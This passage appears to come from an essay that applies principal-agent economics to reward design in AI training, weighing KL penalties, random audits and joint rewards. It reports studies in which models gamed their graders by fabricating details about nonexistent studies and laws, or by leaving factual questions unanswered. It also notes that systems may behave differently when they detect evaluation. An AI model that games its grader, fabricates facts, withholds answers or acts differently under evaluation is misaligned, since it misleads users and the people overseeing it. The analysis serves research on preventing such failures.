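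For example, suppose a system has 10 units of resources to divide between two equally important dimensions. Quality in each dimension rises with the square root of the resources spent on it, and the developers evaluate only the first dimension, at its true value. The best division is 5 units each. With λ at 0.5, the system spends 8 units on the first dimension and 2 on the second, and with λ at 0.9, it spends 9.9 and 0.1. Because quality in each dimension depends only on the resources spent on it, this model leaves out by-products and can't show that unevaluated quality falls where θ is large.

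The competition for resources therefore carries over to AI, but three features of paid workers carry over only in part.

The advantage of hidden weights depends first on risk aversion. Standard reinforcement learning raises a model's average reward, and tossing a coin to decide whether to reward brevity or accuracy gives the same average as rewarding half of each. We therefore shouldn't expect the model to insure itself against an unlucky toss, so hiding the weights no longer helps. Rewarding a combination doesn't require risk aversion, and the teacher in the €200 example balanced her efforts without it. A developer who can score both goods can reward the product of the two scores or the lower score.

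Without risk aversion, the formula's denominator is 1, so noise alone is no reason to keep the reward weak. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an agent's ability to manipulate the measure can limit how strong the best reward is, just as noise does. For AI systems, manipulation is probably the more important reason to keep the reward weak.

A model doesn't get tired as a person does, but developers often restrain it in a similar way with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's outputs drift from those of the model it started as. Doubling the reward is equivalent to halving this penalty, so a developer can weaken a reward by raising the penalty.

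In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against automated graders and checked the results with two stronger graders. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in the training score did not appear in the stronger graders' scores. Quality, as measured by the stronger graders, leveled off but hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the penalty used in training. In an exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty, quality ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with larger penalties. These differences are small and come from single runs, so they are only weak evidence of how much the penalty matters.

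The third feature is intrinsic motivation. A bonus of zero works in Proposition 1 because the contractor does good work anyway. In an AI system, the closest equivalent is what it learned before the current round of training, which Wang and Huang represent by 1 − λ. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat the worker's own motives as fixed, but training changes the system, as when later checkpoints of o3 sided more with their grader. A strong reward may therefore increase λ as well as exploit it. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing behavior with and without evaluation, but this fails if the system can tell when it is being evaluated.

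Developers training a model can also do something few employers can, which is replace the proxy with a better measure for a random sample of outputs. Wang and colleagues audited outputs this way and added a penalty for those the training grader had overrated. In a standard economic model of deterrence, rare audits with large penalties work as well as frequent audits with small ones if the expected penalty is the same. In their experiment, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% at the same expected penalty increased the rate at which judges preferred the model's answers by about 4 points. Rare audits with severe penalties barely improved on having no audits. Frequent audits may have worked better partly because they replace the proxy score, and so reward true quality directly, on more outputs.

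The same experiments show how much the form of a reward matters. Neither grader used in training could check facts, but one rewarded confident details and the other rewarded displays of diligence. Models trained with the first grader invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained with the second did so in only 17% and 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead. Accuracy fell under both rewards, but a developer who checked only for invented facts would have approved the second one.

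### From the two tests to a choice

The production test shows what happens to y as x rises, and the preference test measures how much more x would compensate people for losing a unit of y, including when y is scarcer than it is now. If the gain in x doesn't make up for the loss of y, the choice of how to reward x also depends on whether anyone can observe or protect y.

| Production test | Preference test | Choice | In AI training |
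|---|---|---|---|
| y rises or holds steady | Any result | Reward strongly | Use a small KL penalty and audit y as training continues |
| y falls | The gain in x is worth the loss, even when y is scarcer | Reward strongly, up to the point where welfare peaks | The same, with a limit on training |
| y falls | The gain in x is worth the loss now, but not when y is scarcer | Reward weakly | Use a larger KL penalty or stop training early |
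| y falls | The gain in x is not worth the loss, and someone can observe y | Reward jointly | Score both goods, at least on a random sample, and reward the combination |
| y falls | The gain in x is not worth the loss, and nobody can observe y, but someone can protect what produces it | Constrain | Restrict tools or actions that damage y |
| y falls | The gain in x is not worth the loss, and nobody can observe or protect y | Do not reward | Leave x out of the training reward |

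A class that lacks basic skills may belong in the third row in September and the fourth by spring. In the third row, rewarding x and y jointly is also worth considering if y is easy to measure, because it allows a stronger reward than rewarding x alone.

If a small production test can't distinguish no change in y from a moderate fall, it does not belong in the first row, and the choice of reward depends on how bad that fall would be. If a clinic's patients would accept slightly less friendly doctors for shorter waits, a strong reward may be a reasonable gamble. If the possible loss is in diagnostic accuracy and σ is low, the clinic should start with a weak reward, or have a second doctor recheck a random sample of diagnoses and pay for speed only when those diagnoses are right.
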